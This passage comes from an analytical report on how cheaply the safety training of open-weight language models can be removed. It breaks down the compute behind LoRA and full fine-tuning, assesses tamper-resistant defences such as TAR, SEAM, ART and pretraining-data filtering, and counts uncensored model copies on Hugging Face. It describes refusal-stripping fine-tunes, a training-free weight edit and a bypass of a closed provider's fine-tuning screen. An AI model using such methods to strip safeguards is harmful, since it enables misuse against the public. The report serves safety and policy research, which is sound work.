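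Gade and colleagues say Qi and colleagues' 50.0% came from "10 generations" per prompt, meaning ten tries, but the ten in the original paper is the number of training examples.

Chance also affects the results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on harmless data and repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion weights complied with 73% of 440 unsafe requests after one run and 82% after another. Fraser and colleagues point out that researchers usually do such experiments only once because of the computing required. A rise from 0 to 98% is far too large to be luck, but luck could explain a difference of a few points between two methods, and part of the difference in how much training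 each needed to reach the same score.

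## How much of the fall is due to parameter-efficient fine-tuning?

Volkov credits the fall in GPU-hours to algorithmic improvements. The first he describes is LoRA, the most common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT). He writes that it reduces the number of trained weights "and, by extension, training cost" by three to four orders of magnitude, which would be enough to explain a 2,700-fold fall by itself. But training compute isn't proportional to the number of trained weights. LoRA mainly saves memory. It cuts the arithmetic by about a third and, in the quantised form Volkov used, probably saves little or no time.

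### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original matrix W and trained a correction to it, in the form of a product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r* is the rank of the correction. BA is as large as W and can change every entry, but only *r* × (*d* + *k*) trained numbers determine it. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, gives the example of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a correction of rank 8:

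- full fine-tuning trains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers
- LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 256 times fewer.

The reduction in trained parameters is greater when the matrices are larger, the ranks are lower, or some matrices get no correction. On GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues trained about one ten-thousandth as many parameters as full fine-tuning would.

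Such a low-rank correction works only if the new task needs a simple change to the model. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that this is usually the case, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two was enough, even where the full rank was 12,288. B starts as all zeros, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, the user can add BA to W, and the altered model then runs as fast as the original.

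Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) also trains a few thin matrices, but uses them to correct the model's intermediate results at chosen positions in the text.

### Where the memory goes

For each weight it trains, a GPU has to store the weight itself, a gradient that indicates how the weight should change, and usually two running averages of past gradients. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of more than 780 GB for fully fine-tuning a model with 65 billion weights, or 12 bytes per weight. At the usual 16-bit precision, the weight itself takes up 2 of those bytes, and the other 10 are used to train it.

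LoRA removes nearly all of those 10 bytes because it trains so few parameters. Hu and colleagues used it to cut the memory for fine-tuning GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, which is the size of the model's 175 billion weights at 2 bytes each.

Quantisation then reduces the memory the weights take up. Dettmers and colleagues stored the frozen weights in 4 bits each, or half a byte, and converted them back to 16 bits for calculations. This brought the 65-billion-weight model below 48 GB, and they fine-tuned it on a single GPU in 24 hours.

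*FinLoRA* (2024) gives the memory LoRA uses for the two Llama 3 models in Volkov's study. The table's figures for fully fine-tuning these models assume 12 bytes per weight. An empty cell means none of these sources gives a figure.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, 16-bit weights | LoRA, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 96 GB | 31 GB | 8 GB |
| LLaMA 65B | Over 780 GB | | Under 48 GB |
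| Llama 3 70B | 840 GB | | 43 GB |

*Fine Tuning*, a guide to the Levanter training library, puts full fine-tuning of a 7B model at more than 80 GB. This agrees with the rule of 12 bytes. The table also shows why Volkov could alter the 8B model on a free T4, which has 16 GB of memory. LoRA with 16-bit weights would not have fitted.

Lermen and colleagues used 8-bit weights for their single-GPU run on Llama 2-Chat 70B. They estimated that a model of that size needs 70–80 GB of memory at 8 bits, about as much as the largest A100 holds, and at least 35 GB at 4 bits. *ModuLoRA* (2023) used 2-bit weights to train a 65B model in 22 GB, which fits on a consumer graphics card. Quantised LoRA is still in use. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that it took about 18 GB for a Qwen model with 30 billion weights.

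### Counting the operations

A weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP, each time the model uses it. Full fine-tuning uses each weight three times per token:

1. to compute the model's output
2. to pass the error in that output back to earlier layers
3. to work out how the weight itself should change.

This adds up to six FLOP per weight per token, the rule of thumb used in earlier sections. LoRA skips the third step for frozen weights because they don't change, so each needs only four FLOP per token. It still needs the second step because the error must pass back through the frozen weights to reach the corrections in earlier layers.

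The added weights need all three steps, but there are very few of them. For Ko's matrix, the count per token is

- full fine-tuning: 6 × 16,777,216 ≈ 100.7 million FLOP
- LoRA: 4 × 16,777,216 + 6 × 65,536 ≈ 67.5 million FLOP.

LoRA therefore requires 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, derives the same ratio, slightly more than two-thirds, for matrices in general. The count leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, but these matter mainly for long texts.

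Volkov's remark is also inconsistent with reported full fine-tuning runs. If LoRA cut training compute by three to four orders of magnitude, his five-minute run would have taken 83 to 833 GPU-hours with full fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues removed the refusals of 7B and 13B models with full fine-tuning in at most one GPU-hour, though they used far fewer examples than Volkov. A closer comparison is *AlpaGasus*, in which Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) fully fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to follow instructions. Three passes over about 9,000 examples took 14 minutes on four A100s, or 56 GPU-minutes, which is 0.12 GPU-seconds per example in each pass. If Volkov made one pass over his smaller set of 5,000 pairs, he needed 0.06 GPU-seconds per example, half as much.

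Milder forms of the same assumption appear in other papers. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, write that PEFT reduces the total FLOP by training fewer parameters. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) links a hundredfold cut in trained parameters to "substantially" lower compute. Both are right that PEFT reduces compute, but it saves at most a third, however few parameters are trained.

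This limit also applies to ReFT. In the example above, the added weights account for 0.6% of LoRA's arithmetic, so training 10 to 30 times fewer of them saves almost no compute. Even a method that skipped the backward steps would still have to compute the model's output, which is half of LoRA's arithmetic. The three- to fivefold saving that Volkov reports for the newer methods must therefore come largely from other changes, such as processing less text or running better software.

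### Measured speeds

Although LoRA saves a third of the arithmetic, it can run faster or slower than full fine-tuning. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens per second per GPU with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, a ratio of 1.33. But *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports about 15% lower throughput with LoRA on eight H100s. Ko timed three small models on an A100 and found that the forward and backward passes took between 11% and 47% longer with LoRA. He attributes this to the many small multiplications LoRA adds, which have to run one after another, while GPUs are efficient at a few large ones. His largest model had only 1.5 billion weights, and his timings leave out the final step of updating the weights, where full fine-tuning does much more work.

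*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) goes further and states that LoRA adds FLOP in training, "contrary to popular belief". This is true of the forward pass, in which the model computes BA in addition to W. Over a whole training step, however, LoRA skips far more operations than it adds, as the count above shows. The slowdowns occur because the chip sits idle, not because LoRA requires extra arithmetic.

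Quantisation makes training take longer, because the GPU has to convert the weights back to 16 bits in both the forward and backward passes. *AQLoRA* (Islam, 2026) cites several studies in which quantised LoRA ran at 0.7 to 0.8 times the speed of plain LoRA. The paper's own method, which leaves some layers unquantised, recovers only 5–11%.

Together, these figures suggest that quantised LoRA runs at roughly 0.6 to 1.2 times the speed of full fine-tuning. The upper figure applies if the whole arithmetic saving becomes extra speed and the quantisation penalty is small (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). The lower figure applies if LoRA runs 15% slower and the penalty is large (0.85 × 0.7 ≈ 0.6). Switching from full fine-tuning to quantised LoRA therefore explains little of a fall from hundreds of hours to minutes.

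### Does LoRA need more training?

These speeds are per token, so LoRA would lose its advantage if it needed more text to reach the same result. Thinking Machines Lab tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and the best step size found for each case. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did. It fell behind when the dataset held more information than the added weights could store, and in some settings when the model processed many examples per update. The removal studies used between ten and about 18,000 examples, so the storage limit of the added weights is unlikely to have been a problem.

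Low-rank corrections can also add safety training. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) taught three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights to refuse harmful requests. A rank-1 correction made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and preserved more of their reasoning ability. This suggests that refusal is a simple enough behaviour for a very low-rank correction to add, and perhaps to remove.

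Xue and Mirzasoleiman call LoRA significantly more computationally efficient, but they ran it for ten passes over the data and full fine-tuning for only five. LoRA takes four FLOP per weight per token and full fine-tuning takes six, so the ten LoRA passes took a third more computation than the five full fine-tuning passes. They tested the models after every pass, so LoRA may not have needed all ten.

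LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their scores are equal. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA adds prominent new directions to the weight matrices that full fine-tuning does not, and that these cause most of the forgetting under LoRA. Models still forget less overall with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. This difference matters more for the quality of the altered model than for the computing time.

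### Splitting up the 2,700-fold fall

If PEFT explains so little, something else must explain the difference between Volkov's 223 GPU-hours for "2022" and his five minutes for 2024. The first figure is extrapolated from Alpaca's instruction training, so the following calculation breaks down the published trend, not a measured fall in the compute needed to remove safety training. It is also only illustrative, because it depends on which dataset Volkov timed and how many passes he made over it, and he states neither.

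**Model size.** Going from 65 billion weights to 8 billion cuts compute by a factor of 8.1. Model developers made this possible by training small models better. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B the same instruction training. Llama 2, which Meta had pretrained on twice as much text, scored 49.2% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 44.8% for LLaMA. By 2024 the reduction could have been larger. Volkov notes that Phi-3, with 3.8 billion weights, also matched the 65B model on MMLU.

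The Stanford team trained on 52,000 examples three times each, processing 156,000 in total. If Volkov trained on 5,000 examples once each, he processed about 31 times fewer.

**Frozen weights.** By the count of operations, these save a factor of 1.5.

The three factors multiply to about 380, which leaves a factor of about 7 for faster software and better use of the chip.

Because the factors multiply, we measure each factor's share of the fall as the factor's logarithm divided by the logarithm of the whole fall. The shares below are rounded.

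| Source of the fall | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer training examples | 31 | 44% |
| Smaller model of equal ability | 8.1 | 27% |
| Software and use of the chip | 7 | 25% |
| Frozen weights | 1.5 | 5% |

The other factors leave a sevenfold reduction unexplained, but there is independent evidence for a gain of about that size. Before trying their smaller dataset, Chen and colleagues repeated the original Alpaca training with the same settings and all 52,000 examples. It took 80 minutes on four A100s, or 5.3 GPU-hours, compared with 24 for the Stanford team. This was a 4.5-fold reduction within four months, with full fine-tuning. The improvement was neither steady nor universal, since Levanter's guide gives about 3.5 hours on eight A100s, or 28 GPU-hours, for much the same job. The GPU-hours for the same task on the same type of chip can thus differ fivefold depending on the set-up.

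Another explanation Volkov gives for the speed is FlashAttention, a more efficient way for a GPU to carry out the step in which the model compares tokens with one another. He writes that it reduces training time eightfold. His figure is close to seven, probably by coincidence. Speeding up that step is unlikely to make the whole run eight times faster, because for texts of about 300 tokens it makes up around 1% of an 8B model's arithmetic, though it can take more than 1% of the time.

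### How the shares move

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The row on tokens uses the average lengths that Wang and colleagues report for Alpaca's examples, 27.8 for the prompt and 64.6 for the answer. If these are in tokens, three passes over the data come to 14.4 million tokens. For Volkov's run, the row uses an assumed total of 1.5 million tokens, or 300 per pair.

| Changed assumption | Whole fall | Model size | Training data | PEFT | Remainder |
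|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,700 | 8.1 | 31 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Volkov timed his set of 18,000 pairs | 2,700 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 1.5 | 25 |
| Volkov made three passes over 5,000 pairs | 2,700 | 8.1 | 10 | 1.5 | 21 |
| Data counted in tokens | 2,700 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 1.5 | 23 |
| Quantised LoRA runs at 0.64 times the speed of full fine-tuning | 2,700 | 8.1 | 31 | 0.64 | 17 |
| Fall ends with Llama 3 70B, at 45 minutes | 300 | 0.93 | 31 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
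| Fall starts from Chen and colleagues' 5.3 GPU-hours | 590 | 8.1 | 31 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The split between data and software is very uncertain, and either could be the largest factor, depending on what Volkov did. PEFT's share never exceeds 7%, and it is negative if quantised LoRA is slower than full fine-tuning.

PEFT's share could be as high as about 11%, because fitting a model on one GPU also saves time. Taori and colleagues split Alpaca across eight A100s, and GPUs that share a model spend part of their time exchanging data. Some of the remaining factor of 7 may therefore belong to PEFT. If all of it did, PEFT's factor would be 1.5 × 7 ≈ 10 and its share 30%. But Chen and colleagues gained a factor of 4.5 while still training on four GPUs, which leaves at most 7 / 4.5 ≈ 1.6 to credit to PEFT.

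The data factor partly reflects the difference in task, but researchers also found that instruction training needs much less data than the Stanford team used. Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT score all of Alpaca's examples and kept the best 9,229. With GPT-4 as the judge, a model trained on these beat the original on four sets of test instructions, and training on about 6,000 of them was enough to match the original. On MMLU, however, the version trained on all 52,000 examples scored higher, 40.9% to 38.8%. Dettmers and colleagues similarly found that 9,000 good examples made a better chatbot than 450,000 from another collection.

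These results undermine the first point of Volkov's trend. Chen and colleagues' run on the smaller dataset took 0.93 GPU-hours. Scaling it up to 65 billion weights, as Volkov scaled Alpaca, gives

0.93 × 65/7 ≈ 8.7 GPU-hours.

By July 2023, his own estimation method would therefore have given about nine hours instead of "hundreds of hours" for the same base model with full fine-tuning. This estimate leaves out scoring the examples and the delays from spreading a 65B model over at least ten GPUs.

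### A check in FLOP

For the 2024 run, with frozen weights and the assumed 1.5 million tokens, the estimate is

4 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁶) = 4.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

An A100 can perform at most 9.4 × 10¹⁶ operations in five minutes, so the run would have used 51% of the chip's peak. That is possible but high, since Meta reached 43% in pretraining Llama 2 and quantisation slows the chip down. At Meta's rate, the chip could process 1.3 million tokens in five minutes, or about 255 per pair. (The earlier estimate of 850,000 tokens used the rule of six operations, which applies to full fine-tuning.) Volkov published no token count, so the calculation shows only that his time is plausible for a dataset of this size.

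The original Alpaca run comes out very differently. It required about

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (14.4 × 10⁶) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

while 24 A100-hours hold up to 2.7 × 10¹⁹. The run used about 2% of what the chips could do. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the average lengths may omit the standard wording around each example, but most of those 24 hours went on something other than useful arithmetic.

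Scaled up to 65 billion weights, the Alpaca recipe takes 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 120 times the estimate for Volkov's run. The fall is therefore roughly 120-fold in FLOP, compared with 2,700-fold in GPU-hours. The gap between the two figures comes from comparing an unoptimised run with a well-optimised one. Freezing weights again accounts for a factor of 1.5 in the 120-fold fall.

### One GPU instead of ten

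PEFT made a bigger difference to who could do the work. Yang and colleagues did not have the hardware to fully fine-tune the largest Llama 2, but Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned it on one GPU using quantised LoRA. At 12 bytes per weight, full fine-tuning would have needed 840 GB of memory, or eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs.

This matters less to people who rent GPUs, because eleven GPUs for one hour cost about the same as one GPU for eleven hours, and PEFT does little to reduce the total number of GPU-hours. PEFT does remove the need to find a server with many linked data-centre GPUs and to know how to divide a model among them. It matters most to people who have only one GPU, especially a cheap one. Fully fine-tuning the 8B model would take two 80-gigabyte GPUs, but Volkov fine-tuned it on a free T4. Chan and colleagues' concern about accessible fine-tuning is largely about this wider access.

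A single GPU is no longer enough for the largest models. Thinking Machines Lab says today's leading models have more than a trillion weights. Full fine-tuning at that size would take about 12 TB of memory, or 150 GPUs with 80 GB each. Even at 4 bits per weight, the weights alone take up 500 GB, so quantised LoRA needs at least seven of those GPUs.

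## Can developers make removal expensive again?

Meta did not design Llama 2's safety training to withstand deliberate modification, as one reader pointed out in an online discussion of the 2023 work on the model. The reader argued that Meta wanted to give ordinary users a chat model that behaved safely as delivered, while leaving technical users free to change it. Meta had also published the base model, which has no safety training to remove, and had not tested how easily someone could undo the safety training in the chat version. On this view, it was unfair to call the ease of modification a failure.

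The researchers replied that safety had been one of Meta's main concerns, since the company had held back the 34-billion-weight version on safety grounds. But their main point was that people deciding whether to publish weights should know what resources removal requires. The researchers had expected removal to work to some degree, but they hadn't known how much it would take.

The reader was probably right about Meta's intentions. A company that cared only about how its model behaved as delivered would also hold back a version that fell short. This doesn't change the figures for removing safety training, but it limits what they show. Volkov took five minutes to undo a safeguard that was easy to undo, and a tamper-resistant safeguard, which withstands a lot of modification before it fails, might take much longer.

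### Training a model to resist retraining

The first attempt came before the 2023 studies. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed that adapting a released model to a harmful task should cost as much as starting from scratch. They expressed this as the compute that the released model saves an attacker:

compute saved = (compute needed from random weights) − (compute needed from the released model).

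Starting from a pretrained model instead of training from scratch should save no compute on harmful tasks, but should still save a lot on all other tasks. For a language model, this would be a very high barrier, since pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 would cost about $276,000 at $1.50 per A100-hour.

The method simulates the attack during training. In each round, the training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task and measures how well the copy has learned it. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will learn less, while preserving performance on a permitted task.

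Henderson and colleagues tested this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. They permitted the task of identifying a person's profession from a short biography and blocked the task of identifying the person's gender. The attacker could try 50 combinations of settings, with up to 1,000 training steps (updates to the weights) each. Even so, the protected model was hardly more useful for the blocked task than a model with random weights. The experiment measured only how well an attacker could do with limited data, and the team left the effect on compute to future work. The developer also has to name each harmful task in advance and collect examples of it, which is much harder for everything a chat model should refuse than for one classification task.

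Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted the idea to Llama 3 8B. They found that the earlier objective disrupted only the first few steps of a simulated attack, after which the attacker recovered. Their own method, TAR, uses a different measure of harm and trains the model to minimise

*a* × (harm after a simulated attack) + *b* × (loss of ordinary ability),

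where *a* and *b* set the balance between the two aims. Each simulated attack lasts 64 steps.

TAR suppressed knowledge well. On multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology, the unprotected model scored 70.5%, where guessing would give 25%. The protected model scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 different fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. With four other knowledge-suppression methods, the same attacks brought the score back up to between 61% and 66%.

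TAR did much less to protect refusals. Across five fine-tuning attacks, the average success rate was 63.9% against TAR and 72.5% against the ordinary Llama 3 8B. These averages overstate the protection, because an attacker who can try several methods can use whichever works best. TAR also gave uneven protection against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the kind Volkov used.

The protection also makes the models worse for ordinary users. The versions that suppressed knowledge lost an average of 10.6 percentage points on general knowledge questions, and the version that protected refusals fell from 8.1 to 6.3 on a ten-point test of conversation.

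Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, tried to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. They argue that Henderson and colleagues' models remained vulnerable to stronger attacks because nothing tied harmful and harmless tasks together. Their method, SEAM, ties them together by training the model until the gradient for harmful examples points away from the gradient for harmless ones, so a training step that improves harmful answers makes ordinary answers worse.

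In tests on Llama 2 7B, light attacks left the model's replies largely harmless and heavy attacks wrecked its general abilities. An attacker who wrecks the model still has the original file and can try again with other settings. The defence therefore works only if no setting between light and heavy succeeds.

### Keeping the knowledge out

TAR and SEAM both start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning it. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full text collection and others on versions filtered to remove documents about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. They used a list of key terms to find suspect documents, and in some versions a small language model then reviewed them. The strictest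 filter removed 8.4% of the documents used in the main stage of pretraining. Filtering used less than 1% as many FLOP as training the model.

The filtered models knew much less of the biology used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The team then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on about 24,000 specialist documents. Two passes through the documents came to 305 million tokens and roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models still performed poorly on the tests, whether the team used full fine-tuning or LoRA. The team estimated that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best defences added after pretraining.

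Another of their experiments helps explain the difference. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, with no specialist biology, quickly undid a defence that suppresses knowledge after pretraining, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights, so even unrelated training can bring it back, whereas an attacker has to supply any knowledge that was filtered out of the pretraining data.

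Filtering pretraining data does little to protect refusals. It can keep a specialised fact from a model because few training documents contain the fact, and the model is unlikely to work it out without them. But any model that can follow instructions can follow a harmful one, so a developer can't filter out compliance without filtering out most of what makes the model useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and propensities as a hypothesis. As evidence, they found that models another group had pretrained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

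Casper and colleagues similarly conclude from the research so far that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for refusals or narrower scientific topics. They add that OpenAI found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, so the details of the filter may matter a great deal.

A filtered model can also use information it didn't learn in training. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a relevant passage with each question, the filtered models answered well. A second defence made the supplied information harder to use, but no combination they tried withstood every attack. Their models were also small, far from competitive with others of their size, and not trained to follow instructions, so it is uncertain how well the result carries over to the models people use.

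### From steps to dollars

Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot, but a step can involve one short example or thousands of long ones. Tokens are easier to convert into compute. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on a model with 6.9 billion weights require

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

An A100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 28 hours. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 GPU-hours, which is close to the estimate even though the H200 is a much faster chip. At the speed in the European Commission's H100 example, the same computation would take about seven GPU-hours, so the team's run used far more GPU time than it needed.

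The table compares this attack with three other training runs, using hourly prices of $1.50, which Gade and colleagues assumed, and $3.33, which Volkov's upper limit implies. The row for 500 steps assumes that each step uses 16 texts of 2,048 tokens, as in O'Brien and colleagues' training. All the hours except Volkov's measured time are estimates that assume training at 40% of peak speed.

| Training run | A100-hours | Cost at $1.50 | Cost at $3.33 |
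|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals from Llama 3 8B, as Volkov did | 0.08 | $0.13 | $0.28 |
| 500 steps on an 8B model, as in the tests of TAR | 1.8 | $2.60 | $5.80 |
| 300 million tokens on the filtered 6.9B model | 28 | $42 | $93 |
| Pretraining the 6.9B model from scratch | 50,700 | $76,000 | $169,000 |

Filtering withstood an attack that took over 300 times as much computing time as Volkov's removal. But that attack used only about 1/1,800 of the compute needed for pretraining, so the result falls far short of Henderson and colleagues' goal.

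Casper and colleagues write that thousands of steps of fine-tuning "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars". The cost agrees with the table. The time doesn't fit this attack, since finishing 28 A100-hours of work in half an hour would take 56 A100s, though thousands of smaller steps could be that quick. A higher figure of about $200 has appeared in online discussion of tamper resistance. That works out to about $5.90 per hour for the 34 GPU-hours that O'Brien and colleagues measured. The two guesses differ mainly in the assumed price and efficiency, and most individuals could afford either amount.

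All these amounts are the compute used in attacks that failed. Succeeding by the same method would take more compute, and nobody has measured how much more. A better method might take less, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks could probably recover more than theirs did.

O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that compute would be the main obstacle. Someone who can run 100 steps already has the hardware, code and skill to run several thousand, and the extra steps cost little. Good training material may be harder to get. The specialist documents came from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien's team suggests that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data, with help from experts. If so, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computation. But this is a guess based on one research project, and the team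 notes that nobody knows how much effort must go into a dataset before fine-tuning on it works.

### When other people choose the attacks

People who design a defence usually also choose the attacks used to test it, and outside tests have been much less favourable. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while tests by other groups found that the best defences withstood only several hundred training steps. At the rates in the table, several hundred steps cost a few dollars.

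O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it took a lot of compute and was delicate to use, and because two earlier groups, one led by Xiangyu Qi, had found problems with it. Those groups reported that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less able.

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. They allowed 40 trials per attack and a loss of at most 10% on the MMLU-Pro exam, and every model failed against at least one attack. Each model's worst result on StrongREJECT's scale of 0 to 1 was above 0.74.

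TAR lowered that worst result by 0.12 compared with the unprotected Llama 3 8B. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the exam, while the unprotected model scored about 45%. Some of that gap came from answers that weren't in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers. A developer who used this version would make attacks slightly harder, but every user would get a much weaker model.

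Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves. Only TAR showed any sign of success against malicious attacks. It reduced the average score on one model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

Results were better against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After the team tuned Booster, one of the defences, for this attack, the score on Qwen3-8B after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defence they tuned left scores of at least 0.82. Such defences may therefore help when a company fine-tunes a model on its own documents and a few harmful ones slip in, which is closer to the accidental harm that Llama 2's safety training was meant to prevent.

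Larger models were no harder to alter. In a preliminary test with 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. But TamperBench covers only defences that protect refusals, so none of these results is evidence against filtering.

### A defence against edits without training

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) report in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning raised success rates against models protected by the defenses TAR or SEAM from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

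Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) is a proposed defence against the training-free edit that Volkov called Ortho. Like TAR, ART simulates the attack during training. At each step, it tries the edit on each layer of the model in turn and finds the layer where the edit does most to bring out harmful text. It then adjusts the weights to make the model worse at producing such text even after the edit. A second term in the training objective keeps the unedited model refusing harmful requests. Developers can apply ART alone or on top of another defence.

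The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B for a fine-tuning attack and for the edit.

| Defence | After fine-tuning | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART alone cut the edit's success rate by a third but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining ART with TAR gave the best overall protection, but each attack still succeeded on at least 43% of the requests. On Gemma 3 1B, a smaller model from Google, ART alone reduced the edit's success rate from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM reduced it from 80% to 64%, and adding ART to TAR reduced it from 76% to 55%.

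ART had mixed side effects. On the Gemma model, ART alone raised the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refused from 0% to 11%. Adding ART to SEAM raised the share from 3% to 9%, while adding it to TAR lowered the share from 13.5% to 5%. The quality of ordinary answers changed little with ART alone and improved slightly with the two combinations.

These results need replication before anyone relies on them. In another experiment in the same paper, with the same base model and test requests, the edit succeeded against TAR only 26% of the time, compared with 83% in the table. The gap suggests that the outcome depends heavily on how researchers train the defence and set up the attack. ART also prepares a model for one known kind of edit, so it may offer little protection against others.

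Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection will have to remove harmful knowledge from the model, because a model that still has it will remain open to simple attacks. This agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' results, but removing knowledge only addresses harms that depend on specialised knowledge. A scam email or a harassing message requires little beyond the ability to write, which no developer can filter out.

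### What closed models can do instead

A company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model through its service can screen their training examples, reject a job or close an account. In 2023, Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service to make a model comply with harmful requests. In *No, of course I can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) spent about $85 to do the same with a later model, GPT-4o.

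Screening accounts for only part of that difference, because the later study also used 1,000 training examples instead of 10. But when Kazdan and colleagues submitted openly harmful examples, OpenAI's screening blocked the job. OpenAI paid them a bounty for reporting the approach that did work. It can change its screening in response to such reports, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can improve only the next release.

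## What else must a misuser pay for once removal is cheap?

The cost of misuse is everything an actor must spend to cause a given harm with a model's help, and removing safety training is one part of it. The actor also needs a capable enough model, hardware to run it and some skill. Some harms require specialist data, physical materials and labour as well.

### Most users pay nothing for removal

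Only the person who alters a model bears the costs described in the earlier sections, because everyone else can download the result. According to Volkov, a good altered copy of Llama 3 70B was public 20 days after the model's release.

In a November 2025 talk, Casper (*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, 2025) put the number of such copies at about 7,000, based on a keyword search of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) used a longer list of keywords, included doubtful cases and counted 8,608. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 among more than 700,000 models.

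These totals don't show how many people did the work themselves, because many altered models are repackaged copies. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original alterations and 8,164 copies between January 2024 and March 2026, so about 70% of the combined total were copies. A language model sorted them and no human checked the sorting, so the split is approximate.

Most of the copies are compressed to run on ordinary computers, which lowers the user's costs by saving another step. The copies also make removal hard to reverse. After 10a Labs had collected its data, one large account disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but copies were still circulating.

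Spread over all the downloads, the cost of removal is tiny. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per altered model. If the $500 version of Kimi K2.5 reached that figure, the cost would be

$500 / 15,461 ≈ 3 cents per download.

A few popular models raise the average number of downloads, and one person may download the same model several times, so the cost per user of a typical model would be higher. It would still be small compared with the other costs.

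The downloaded models mostly work as intended. Sokhansanj tested 20 of them, and on average they complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Volkov achieved higher rates, 93% and 97%, but with different requests.

A user avoids the work of removal only if someone has already altered the model they want. 41% of the entries 10a Labs found had between 3 and 8 billion weights. A person who wants a very large or newly released model may have to wait for someone else to alter it or do the work themselves.

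### A capable enough model

The most expensive component is the model itself, which its developer pays for. To illustrate the cost a misuser would otherwise face, Chan and colleagues start with a reported $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and suppose that this cost halves every nine months. It would then take about 12 years to fall to $1,000.

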